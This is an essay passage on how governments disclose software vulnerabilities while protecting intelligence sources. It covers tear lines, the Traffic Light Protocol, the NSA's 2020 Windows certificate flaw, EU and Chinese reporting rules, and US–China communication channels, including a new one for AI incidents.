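The main official change in 2026 concerns flaws that the government wants fixed. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity work with voluntary help from industry. The clause, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), requires the Treasury to work with several bodies, including the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws.

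Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to the products' makers through CISA's existing disclosure system, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A CISA official said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* that by late October it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts interviewed by Geller (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

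None of these accounts describes a change to the 2017 charter. The two systems could still affect each other, because the NSA has a role in both. A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle might reasonably ask whether the NSA could use it before the maker has a fix. The charter exempts outside reports from review if the government intends to disclose them quickly, but it is unclear what "quickly" means when thousands of reports are waiting. An explicit promise that agencies will not use flaws submitted to Gold Eagle would give companies a better reason to take part.

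## Removing the source from a report and choosing who delivers it

When a government discloses a vulnerability, the wording of the warning and the choice of who delivers it both affect how much the recipient can learn about the source. Intelligence agencies "sanitise" the original report, keeping what the recipient can act on and removing what points to the source.

### How an editor sanitises a report

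The editor first separates what the recipient must do from how the agency knows. The warning should include an instruction to take a login page off the internet but omit the telephone call that prompted it. Some details help the recipient but can also expose the source. For example, the internet address of an attacker's server lets the recipient block it, but if the attacker used that server for only one operation, including the address would show him which operation the agency had watched.

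The editor then looks for a second, true explanation of the finding. If an agency learned of a software flaw from an intercepted message, its technicians can buy the product and reproduce the flaw. The agency can then truthfully say that it confirmed the flaw by testing. An invented explanation is riskier. Churchill could attribute Enigma intelligence to "a trusted agent" because Stalin could not easily check, but a software maker will ask for the test results. Even a true explanation may make a suspicious reader wonder why the technicians chose that product that week.

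Exact dates and quantities can identify a single document, so the editor makes them less precise. In May 1943 the Allies traced a U-boat message to one escort's report partly because both gave the same exact time. A foreign service could trace a warning the same way, but writing "early May" instead of the exact date and time would make this much harder.

Finally, the editor compares the draft with everything the agency has already released. Suppose one warning contains a fact that 12 officials in a foreign ministry knew, and a later warning contains a fact that ten officials there knew. Either warning alone leaves at least ten suspects, but if only two officials knew both facts, anyone who has both warnings can narrow the search to those two. The editor must also compare versions written for different allies, since the allies may share them with each other.

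### Tear lines and markings

American agencies often write the releasable version of a report at the same time as the secret one. They call it a tear line because, on paper reports, they put it below a line where an officer could tear the page. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines a tear line as the part of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. A tear line has looser restrictions than the full report and, where possible, a lower classification. The Federation of American Scientists still listed the directive as current in July 2026.

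The editor may leave out several kinds of information, including anything that identifies the source and anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. But the remaining facts and judgements must be consistent with the original, so the directive does not permit a false cover story that changes the substance.

Some reports are marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means recipients need permission from the agency that wrote the report before passing it on. This protects the source but could leave an official unable to warn the people in danger. Agencies must therefore attach a tear line to most ORCON reports that contain threat information.

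An official who needs a tear line for another report can ask for one and suggest the wording. The originating agency normally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. It must explain a refusal, and the official can appeal to the head of the agency and eventually to the director of national intelligence. Without such pressure, agencies would probably cut too much. An agency loses its source if a warning reveals it, but the harm from a vague warning usually falls on someone else.

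ODNI's *ICD 710*, an older directive on markings, directs agencies to decide separately how highly to classify a report and whether to restrict its circulation further. For example, an agency can mark a secret report as releasable to Britain and Australia but not to other allies. Agencies are supposed to choose the lowest classification and the loosest restrictions that are appropriate.

Companies and response teams usually work with unclassified information and use a simpler system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard from an international association of incident response teams, has four labels. The sender chooses one to show how far the recipient may pass the information:

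- TLP:RED, only to the individuals who receive it;
- TLP:AMBER, to people in their organisation and its clients who need to know;
- TLP:GREEN, within their wider community;
- TLP:CLEAR, to anyone.

The current version of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) dates from August 2022. HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years* explains that it renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, a stricter form of AMBER that limits sharing to the recipient's organisation. CISA adopted this version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that recipients should consult the author before sending information to third parties. The system relies on trust, since a label can't stop anyone from forwarding an email.

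Markings control who reads a report but don't make it convincing. American analysts normally describe their sources so that readers can judge the analysis, as ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires, but a tear line removes much of this description. The 2012 directive partly makes up for the loss. Agencies passing on unevaluated threats against specific people or places in the United States must call the source "potentially credible" if they have grounds for believing it and "undetermined" if they can't tell. They should also add whatever context they safely can, and tell recipients if they later change their minds about the source. But "potentially credible" could describe both an intercepted conversation between the plotters and a plausible informant, and a police chief might respond very differently to the two.

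### One report in three versions

Suppose that on 3 March an agency intercepts a message between two officers of a hostile intelligence service. One of them writes that he has been inside the network of an allied country's energy ministry since 11 February. He got in through the ministry's Tarn 5, a fictional device that lets staff log in from home. A very long user name makes the device run his commands. He plans to enter the finance and transport ministries next, and he mentions the address of the server he is using. The maker of the Tarn 5 doesn't know about the flaw.

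The country under attack is a close ally that already exchanges signals intelligence with the agency, so it can receive nearly everything:

> Intercepted messages show that a hostile service entered your energy ministry on 11 February through the login page of a Tarn 5. A very long user name makes the device run the attacker's commands. The finance and transport ministries are the next targets. The attacker is using the server at the attached address. Do not discuss this report on any of the three ministries' networks.

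Before writing to the wider alliance, the agency reproduces the flaw in its own laboratory:

> A state-backed group is using an unpatched flaw in the login page of the Tarn 5 to enter government networks. Take the page off the public internet and search your logs from 1 January for very long user names. Our technicians have reproduced the flaw and can demonstrate it.

The public hears nothing until the maker has a fix:

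> A flaw in the Tarn 5 could let an attacker take control of the device. Install version 5.3. If you cannot, allow logins only from inside your own network.

| Version | What the reader loses | Reason to believe it | What the intruder could learn from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally | The wording of the message and the officers' names | A date and a server address to check | Someone is reading his messages |
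| Wider alliance | The victim, next targets, server address and date of entry | A demonstration of the flaw | Someone has noticed the attacks |
| Public | Any mention of attacks | The maker's own fix | The flaw is no longer secret |

Because the date is blurred, alliance members who search up to 3 March have to examine 62 days of logs, when 21 would have been enough. They may also feel safe if they find no long user names, but an intruder might have deleted those entries and still be connected to the server that the agency left out of its report.

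The public version gives administrators little reason to hurry. A sentence saying that attackers are already using the flaw, like the one in Apple's bulletin on CoreGraphics, would help, but that would also alert the intruder. The agency might add the sentence once the energy ministry has removed the intruder.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, identify two general problems with "scrubbed" disclosures. The removed details are often the ones that would have made the disclosure useful, and without them a recipient may suspect manipulation, because the discloser usually has a stake in the outcome. The laboratory test in the example addresses that suspicion only for the flaw, so a member that distrusts the agency could still doubt that a state-backed group is using it.

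Publishing a whole document may not persuade readers if they can't tell where it came from. In 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document containing calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. An article in Foreign Policy (2012) argued that outsiders knew too little about the document for it to strengthen the case that Iran was working on a bomb.

### Telling the maker

A direct notice to the affected government is fast and lets its experts ask questions, but the government knows who sent it. The ambassadors' obscure note to France had this drawback. For a software flaw, the discloser often goes to the maker instead, since only the maker can repair every copy. In coordinated disclosure, the finder's report usually includes a way to reproduce the fault. The maker confirms the fault, prepares and tests a fix, and agrees on a publication date with the finder. Some finders set a deadline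 so that the maker can't postpone the fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days.

The NSA followed this route with CVE-2020-0601, the Windows flaw for which it accepted public credit. On 14 January 2020, Microsoft published the fix and the NSA published its own advisory, *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020).

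The flaw was in how Windows checked certificates, the digital documents that vouch for a website or a program's publisher. Some certificates use elliptic curves, on which a computer can easily multiply a point by a number but cannot in practice work backwards to find the number. The owner of a certificate takes a standard starting point *G*, multiplies it by a secret number *d*, and publishes the result as the public key *Q*:

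*Q* = *dG*

Windows recognised a trusted certificate by its public key, *Q*, but didn't properly check that a new certificate with the same *Q* also used the standard starting point, *G*. An attacker could therefore choose a secret number *e* and calculate a different starting point, *G′*, for which *eG′* = *Q*. The easiest choice is *e* = 1, which makes *G′* the same as *Q*. Because the attacker's secret number matched the trusted public key, Windows would accept his signature as the real owner's.

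The NSA's advisory on a critical Windows vulnerability described the affected versions, the danger, and how to detect an attack, but not how or when the agency had found the flaw. Anne Neuberger, who ran the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, discussed it with reporters. According to Schneier, in *Critical Windows Vulnerability Discovered by NSA*, she said the agency had found the flaw through its own security research, but did not answer when asked how long ago. Schneier's favourite theory was that the NSA had found it among another country's cyberweapons, but he saw no reason to doubt her account. Both could be true, because finding it there might have prompted the research.

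Neuberger said the NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before but had "never permitted attribution" (Euronews, 2020). This time Microsoft asked whether it could name the agency. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the NSA agreed in order to build trust and encourage people to install the fix. Its name probably did encourage them, because people assume the NSA knows what a capable attacker could do. The credit also revealed little, since few governments can have doubted that the agency could find flaws in Windows.

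Even so, the secret partly leaked before the announcement. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) recounts that on 13 January a security analyst named Dormann publicly hinted that the next day's updates would be unusually important, calling it "a hunch". He gave no technical details, but an attacker who already knew of the flaw could have taken the hint as a reason to exploit it before it was patched.

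### Why a patch shows where the flaw was

As Levy warned, attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after the fix. Software can split both versions into functions and match them up. Most are identical. In the ones that differ, the attacker looks for a new check, such as a limit on the length of a user name, and then writes an input that would fail it. That input may work as an exploit on any unpatched machine.

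A software maker can't remove all evidence of a flaw from a patch, because the patch has to contain the repair. It can publish a vague description and release several fixes together, as Microsoft did in January 2020. The CISA alert *Critical Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Windows Operating Systems* covers the certificate flaw, CVE-2020-0601, and two flaws in another Windows component. But releasing fixes together only gives attackers more changes to examine, and Microsoft had already said which file contained the certificate flaw.

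The NSA also told administrators how to detect the attack: look for certificates that only partly matched a standard curve, especially if they included the public key of a trusted certificate. A reader who understood elliptic curves could work out the attack from that advice. The agency presumably accepted this because it expected sophisticated attackers to understand the flaw "very quickly" anyway. Schneier notes that someone demonstrated the attack in less than 24 hours.

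After a patch appears, the discloser's main concern is how quickly people install it. CISA gave American civilian agencies ten days to install this one. Other precautions were less reliable. *A Very Important Patch Tuesday*, from Sixteenth Air Force, the US Air Force's information warfare command, warned that no method of detecting or blocking the attack was complete.

A patch reveals the flaw but usually very little about the source. Anyone can learn from the January patch what Windows had failed to check, but not how the NSA noticed. The maker is therefore a good intermediary for a discloser that is willing to give up the flaw but wants to protect its source.

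### Response teams and joint advisories

Most countries have a national team that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks and passes on warnings. It receives reports from companies, researchers and foreign teams, so readers of its alerts often can't tell who supplied the information. This protects the source better if the team has many contributors and no obvious connection to an intelligence agency. A warning from Britain's NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, may make readers suspect that the information was intercepted. The team also has to answer questions about findings it didn't make, and may need to ask the original source each time.

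Several governments can issue a joint advisory, which makes it harder to tell which of them had the source. In May 2023, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly described a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon. Microsoft published its own research on the group the same day, so readers could check much of the warning against it without the governments having to explain what else they knew. But every agency has to approve a joint advisory, so the most cautious one can remove a detail that the others would have released.

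### Searching a partner's network together

US Cyber Command sends teams abroad on "hunt forward" missions to look for intruders on partners' networks, at the partners' invitation. One team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and another went to Albania after Iranian attacks on its government later that year.

These missions let the host see the evidence on its own machines. An American team may arrive with secret intelligence about where an intruder is hiding, but once it finds the intruder's software on the host's network, both governments can cite that discovery instead. They can send a copy of the software to security companies, which can then protect their customers without learning about the intelligence.

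If the team goes straight to one computer among thousands, the host will still realise that the team already knew something. A wider search hides this but takes longer, and the intruder may notice and remove his tools. The host also has to let a foreign military examine its networks. A government that worries about American spying may prefer to get a list of things to look for and do the search itself.

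### International bodies that receive secrets

Sometimes a government wants to persuade many countries but trusts only a few of them with its evidence. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The United States might give Britain and Australia raw intelligence about a secret nuclear site but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the agency's board.

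Their solution is to give the evidence to the international organisation in confidence. The organisation's experts check it against other information, and the organisation may send inspectors, if it has any. It then publishes a conclusion, or new evidence of its own, without the sensitive details. This works only if governments trust the organisation to keep secrets and other members trust it to judge fairly.

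Carnegie and Carson begin their book with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian forces were able to go back, destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The United States supported the tribunal but withheld intelligence from it. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, the United States shared more, which helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

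The IAEA changed in a similar way in the early 1990s. Until then it had mostly verified what members declared about their own nuclear activities, but after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, it began to accept intelligence from members about one another. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book, American intelligence later allowed the agency to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, used data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of proliferation to argue that better protection led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

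This is good evidence that confidentiality helps, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the events that produced the reforms. The discovery in Iraq and the end of the Cold War made it easier to change the IAEA, and they could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence with it even under the old rules.

A confidential channel also lets governments choose whom to expose. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country, and according to the review, this has brought more scrutiny to Iran than to Pakistan, an American ally. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) likewise considered such sharing risky for both sides, though essential for verifying arms control agreements.

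Leaks are another risk. An official at one international organisation told the political scientists Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Carnegie and Carson reasonably point out that the organisation still kept secrets from everyone else. That would be less reassuring if it stored unpatched software flaws, since the states most able to break in would also be among those most able to use them.

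According to the review, the book suggests cybersecurity as another use for these systems. They would work better for attributing attacks than for disclosing software flaws. An international body could examine secret evidence that a particular government was behind an attack and announce only its conclusion. It could also confirm a software flaw more easily than a hidden nuclear site, because its technicians could reproduce the flaw. But users can't protect themselves if they are told only that a product is unsafe. They need a fix, which will reveal the flaw.

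### Europe's duty to report

The European Union has recently created a confidential channel that companies have to use. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that disclosure by companies previously depended mainly on voluntary cooperation. The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026 for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) confirms that the online platform for the reports opened the same day.

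Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The maker reports once, to the response team of the country where it has its main establishment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, normally sees the report at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, which for a popular phone could mean all 27 member states.

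This could complicate a quiet warning from an intelligence agency. Suppose the agency tells a European software maker about a flaw and adds that it has seen a foreign service exploiting it. If the maker considers the evidence reliable, it has to start reporting within a day, and officials in many countries may soon know that somebody has noticed the attack. To avoid this, the agency could describe only the flaw, but the maker would then have less reason to hurry, and European response teams might not hear about the attack until much later.

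In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected to the plan in an open letter. They warned that it would give many government agencies access to a collection of unpatched flaws, which spies and criminals would try to steal, and that agencies might use the flaws themselves. The specialists wanted makers to report only after a fix was available and the law to forbid governments from using the reports for intelligence or attack.

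The main reply is that the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. At least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, and a national team that knows of the attacks can help potential victims before the fix is ready. Early reports also need to give only the general nature of the flaw, and the full description is due after the fix. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency must secure the platform and protect what companies submit. Under rules the Commission adopted in December 2025, a national team can delay passing a report to other national teams in exceptional cases.

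This answers much of the objection about theft. A thief would get a list of vulnerable products and a rough idea of each flaw, but usually not a working exploit. The list would still be valuable, because it would show a skilled attacker where to look while users had no fix. A flaw that one careful spy service is using against a few ministries becomes far more dangerous if criminals learn of it too. This is a weaker answer to the objection about use by governments, since platform security can't stop an authorised reader from passing a report to an intelligence agency. Companies that also sell in China have the same worry about the Chinese government, because Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the state.

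## Disclosure when a rival will learn of the flaw

If a company must report flaws to a rival government, a warning to the company may reach that government too. This isn't always bad, because rivals use much of the same software. Ministries in Beijing and Washington both run Windows and Linux, so a flaw in either operating system puts both governments at risk.

Attacks can also get out of control. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which began in Ukrainian accounting software and later disrupted Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at the Russian interior ministry. If a government knows of a flaw that could start such an outbreak, it has a selfish reason to want its rivals to fix the flaw.

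American officials reasoned similarly about nuclear accidents. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a speech in Michigan that described permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. He wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. He explained the idea but kept the engineering secret.

A government may also hope for warnings in return. This is a weaker reason, since neither side can see what the other is holding back. Two governments could agree to disclose the flaws they both know about, but they would need a way to identify those flaws without revealing the others.

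The discloser loses any access it had through the flaw and may help the rival's hackers attack people who have no fix. The rival may also identify the source, which is especially dangerous if the source is inside the rival's government.

How much a warning helps hackers varies most from case to case. It helps them most when the flaw is new to them and a fix is still weeks away. If they are already using the flaw, they learn only that somebody has noticed. Releasing a fix for a widely sold product eventually reveals the flaw to every government, so the discloser mainly controls whether a rival learns of it sooner.

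### Governments, companies and leaky partners

A rival government can order its ministries to protect themselves, but it can also pass the flaw to its hackers. A company in the rival country is often a better recipient because it may have engineers who can repair the product and customers who will complain if it doesn't. But the state can read the company's email or compel the company to talk.

A friendly partner with a leak is harder to plan for, because the discloser doesn't know when the rival will learn of the flaw or how much it will learn. The British and American delegates who discussed French ciphers in 1951 assumed that someone in Paris was passing secrets to Moscow. With such a partner, it is safest to write every warning as though the rival will read it, and to wait if possible until the warning can include a remedy.

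### Intel's Chinese customers

On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero told Intel and other chipmakers about the flaws now known as Meltdown and Spectre. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and doing the work early. If a prediction is wrong, or the program wasn't allowed to read the data, the processor discards the result. But the discarded work still changes the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out the secret data by measuring how long the processor takes to fetch different items.

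Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre let an attacker make other programs leak their secrets. Both were particularly dangerous for cloud companies, whose customers share processors.

The companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018, but press reports forced them to do so on 3 January. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given advance notice to a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not to the US government. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news.

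Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly known, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared the information speculative and baseless. Lenovo said a confidentiality agreement protected the information. The suspicion that China used the flaws during those months is plausible, but nobody has published evidence for it.

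Intel had good reason to tell Lenovo, which had to distribute updates for its computers, and Alibaba, which runs one of the world's largest clouds. Its reason for not telling the US government was weaker. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, but that was also true when it told its customers. Telling the US government at the same time would have removed any head start the Chinese government had over American defenders, though it would also have revealed the flaws to the NSA.

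A company's nationality was also a poor guide to whether it needed the warning. Joyent, an American cloud company, was not in the early group and had to scramble in January to protect its customers.

### The British centre for Huawei's equipment

Britain chose to report flaws routinely to Huawei, a Chinese company. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei paid for the centre, but the analysts held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official supervised it. The analysts studied Huawei's source code and reported what they found to the telephone companies and to Huawei.

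The board's 2019 report said the centre had passed on several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues the previous year. In one product, the analysts found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, the encryption software, in four versions. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The board blamed poor engineering and said it did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

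Source protection was easy here because Huawei had supplied the code, which gave every finding an obvious and innocent explanation. The arrangement could also have given GCHQ cover for disclosing a flaw it had learned of elsewhere, if the analysts then found it in the code themselves, though there is no evidence that this happened.

The danger was that Chinese agencies might obtain the reports and use the flaws against Huawei's customers in other countries before Huawei fixed them. Huawei's repairs were sometimes slow or faulty. According to the board's 2020 report, analysts found flaws in broadband equipment so serious that British operators had to take extraordinary precautions, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem.

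The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same program twice from the same source code, so the analysts could not simply rebuild the program and compare it with the one in use. In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had made the company's supply of chips uncertain.

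### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on flaws in "network products", a term that covers most software and connected hardware. Since 1 September 2021, a maker that learns of a flaw in its product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must name the product and the affected versions, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws but don't require it. They forbid researchers to give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

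China's reporting duty is broader than Europe's, which covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The time a fix takes also matters more under China's rule. If a researcher gives a maker the usual 90 days to fix a flaw, the Chinese government could know about it for 88 days before the public does.

Under the rules, the ministry's platform passes the reports to a centre connected with the police and to CNCERT, the national response team. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that CNCERT shared flaws with partner organisations, including a contractor that had worked for the military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

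Other evidence is circumstantial. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, with the American one. The Chinese database usually published flaws faster, but it was often slow to publish those most useful to attackers. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the new rules were a likely reason. The hackers could also have become more skilful.

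None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. The best-documented similar case predates the rules. In November 2018, a researcher won $200,000 for an iPhone exploit at a Chinese hacking contest. MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese intelligence used the exploit against Uyghurs before Apple released a fix two months after the contest.

Beijing describes the rules as a way to get flaws fixed. They require makers to repair their products and tell users, and they prohibit anyone from using flaws to endanger network security. Chinese officials deny sponsoring hacking and accuse the United States of hoarding flaws. The accusation has some basis, since the American charter openly allows agencies to keep some flaws secret, but the charter doesn't compel private companies to report flaws to the government.

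Companies in China have reason to take the rules seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division told the Apache Software Foundation about a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many websites use to keep records. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a cooperation agreement with the division for six months because the division hadn't promptly told the government. Alibaba didn't make Log4j, so the ministry apparently expected more than the rules require. A foreign company that warns a Chinese partner about a flaw should probably assume that the ministry will expect the partner to report it too.

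### Microsoft's early notices

Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws before it releases the fixes. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives them time to update their products to detect attacks, so customers have some protection on the day attackers start comparing the old and new versions of Windows. Most members get the details a day in advance, and some trusted ones up to two weeks early.

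Members have leaked before. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese company, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after exploit code for a Windows flaw appeared online.

The programme came under suspicion again in 2025. In May a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July. It said attackers had started trying to use the flaws on 7 July, and it attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which organised the contest, pointed out that Microsoft had sent its partners details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and he thought someone had leaked the information.

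The dates fit a leak from the programme, but they also fit other explanations. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves after hearing that SharePoint had been hacked at the contest. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint, so details of the flaws could also have reached the attackers that way.

In August Microsoft said it had restricted what it gave members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would no longer receive sample exploit code in advance. According to Bloomberg, they would get a general written description at the same time as the fix.

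How much this reduces the chance of a leak depends on which members are likely to leak. Suppose the programme has 100 members, the restriction affects 12 of them, and each member has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a notice. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Removing the 12 members lowers it only to 59 per cent. But if those 12 each have a 10 per cent chance of leaking and the others only 0.1 per cent, removing them lowers the chance from 74 per cent to 8 per cent.

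These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's decision makes sense only if something like the second case is true. China's reporting rule is a reason to think so, because it could make even an honest member pass the notice on. But the decision means that Chinese customers of those security companies now have less protection in the first hours after a fix.

### A line to Moscow that gave away no ciphers

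A government that wants to warn a rival directly needs a secure line, and setting one up can reveal secrets. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, and the line opened on 30 August 1963.

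Both sides had to be able to encipher their messages without showing each other how they protected their own. They chose one-time tape, a method that had been public for decades. A teleprinter represents each character as five digits, each 0 or 1. The cipher machine combines them with five random digits from a tape, writing 0 where the two digits match and 1 where they differ:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
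| Message character | 10110 |
| Character on the key tape | 01100 |
| What goes down the line | 11010 |

The machine at the other end has a copy of the tape and combines 11010 with 01100 in the same way to get back 10110. Someone tapping the cable learns nothing, because each of the 32 possible message characters would produce 11010 with some equally likely key character. This is true only if the tape is random and secret and the operators never use the same stretch twice.

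The machines that did the combining were Norwegian and sold commercially, so neither country had to hand over a cipher machine of its own. American teleprinters went to Moscow and East German ones with Cyrillic letters went to Washington, so each capital could receive the other's messages in the original language.

Each country produced the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered copies through its embassy in the other capital. If one side made its tapes carelessly, it endangered mainly its own messages. The only cryptographic material each side gave away was random characters, although the other side could have studied them for patterns that revealed the method used to generate them.

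Governments that share a secure line also need to agree on when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the idea to computers. They agreed that their response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software, and that each government could ask about worrying incidents over a link between their nuclear risk centres. In October 2016 President Obama used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails by then, so he could use the link to complain, but it had done little to prevent the leaks.

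### Warnings to Tehran and Moscow

The United States warned two hostile governments of terrorist attacks in early 2024. A 2015 intelligence directive requires American agencies to warn people of any nationality when the agencies have credible and specific information that someone plans to kill them. Agencies can give the warning anonymously to protect a source, and can withhold it if it would put their sources or staff in too much danger.

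On 3 January two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for General Qassem Soleimani. The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had privately warned Iran beforehand that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was planning an attack. The officials said the warning was specific enough about the location to be useful. It is unclear what Iran did with it.

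The warning to Russia is better documented. On 7 March the American embassy in Moscow advised its citizens to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside the city. According to the Washington Post, American officials had privately named that venue to the Russians as a possible target.

Three days before the attack, President Putin had dismissed the public Western warnings, saying they resembled blackmail. Afterwards the head of Russia's security service said the American information had been general. His account and the American one can both be true if the Americans named the place but not the people. Guards can use the name of a concert hall, but investigators need names and telephone numbers, and sharing those could have revealed whose messages the Americans were reading. The New York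 Times reported that, for this reason, American officials had shared no more than they considered necessary.

The public warning may also have made it easier for officials to relax. It covered two days, and the attack came 15 days later. An official who had posted extra guards and seen nothing happen could have concluded that the Americans were wrong or were trying to cause alarm.

A warning can work despite hostility. In December 2017 Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip about a planned attack in St Petersburg, after Russian officers had detained the suspects. Relations were bad then too, though much better than in 2024.

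The Russians could not test whether gunmen were coming the way they could have tested a software flaw. But even a government that has reproduced a flaw might suspect a trick, such as a suggested repair that opens another hole, and its own technicians would have to check the repair.

### What the UN norm asks of governments

Rivals have agreed in principle that flaws should be reported. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, drew up 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms the same year. In 2021 another group of experts explained how to apply them and recommended national policies for coordinated disclosure and legal protection for researchers.

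Many states have done some of this. The Netherlands published disclosure guidelines in 2013, and EU law now requires every member state to name a response team that can act as an intermediary between researchers and product makers. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a serious incident. More than 100 countries have joined it.

The norm is too vague to settle the hard cases. It doesn't specify who should receive a report or how soon, and it doesn't forbid governments to keep flaws for their own use. So the United States can support it while withholding some zero-days, and China can support it while collecting reports of flaws from every maker within two days. Both can reasonably say they encourage reporting. A state that wants to warn a rival can cite the norm as a respectable reason, but the norm doesn't commit any state to do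 so.

### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The newest arrangement between rivals covers AI accidents. Shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that they discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The two presidents then approved the idea.

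The Chinese and U.S. governments describe their AI agreement in nearly the same words. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next in November, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The fact sheet says both leaders agreed to use that term, but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

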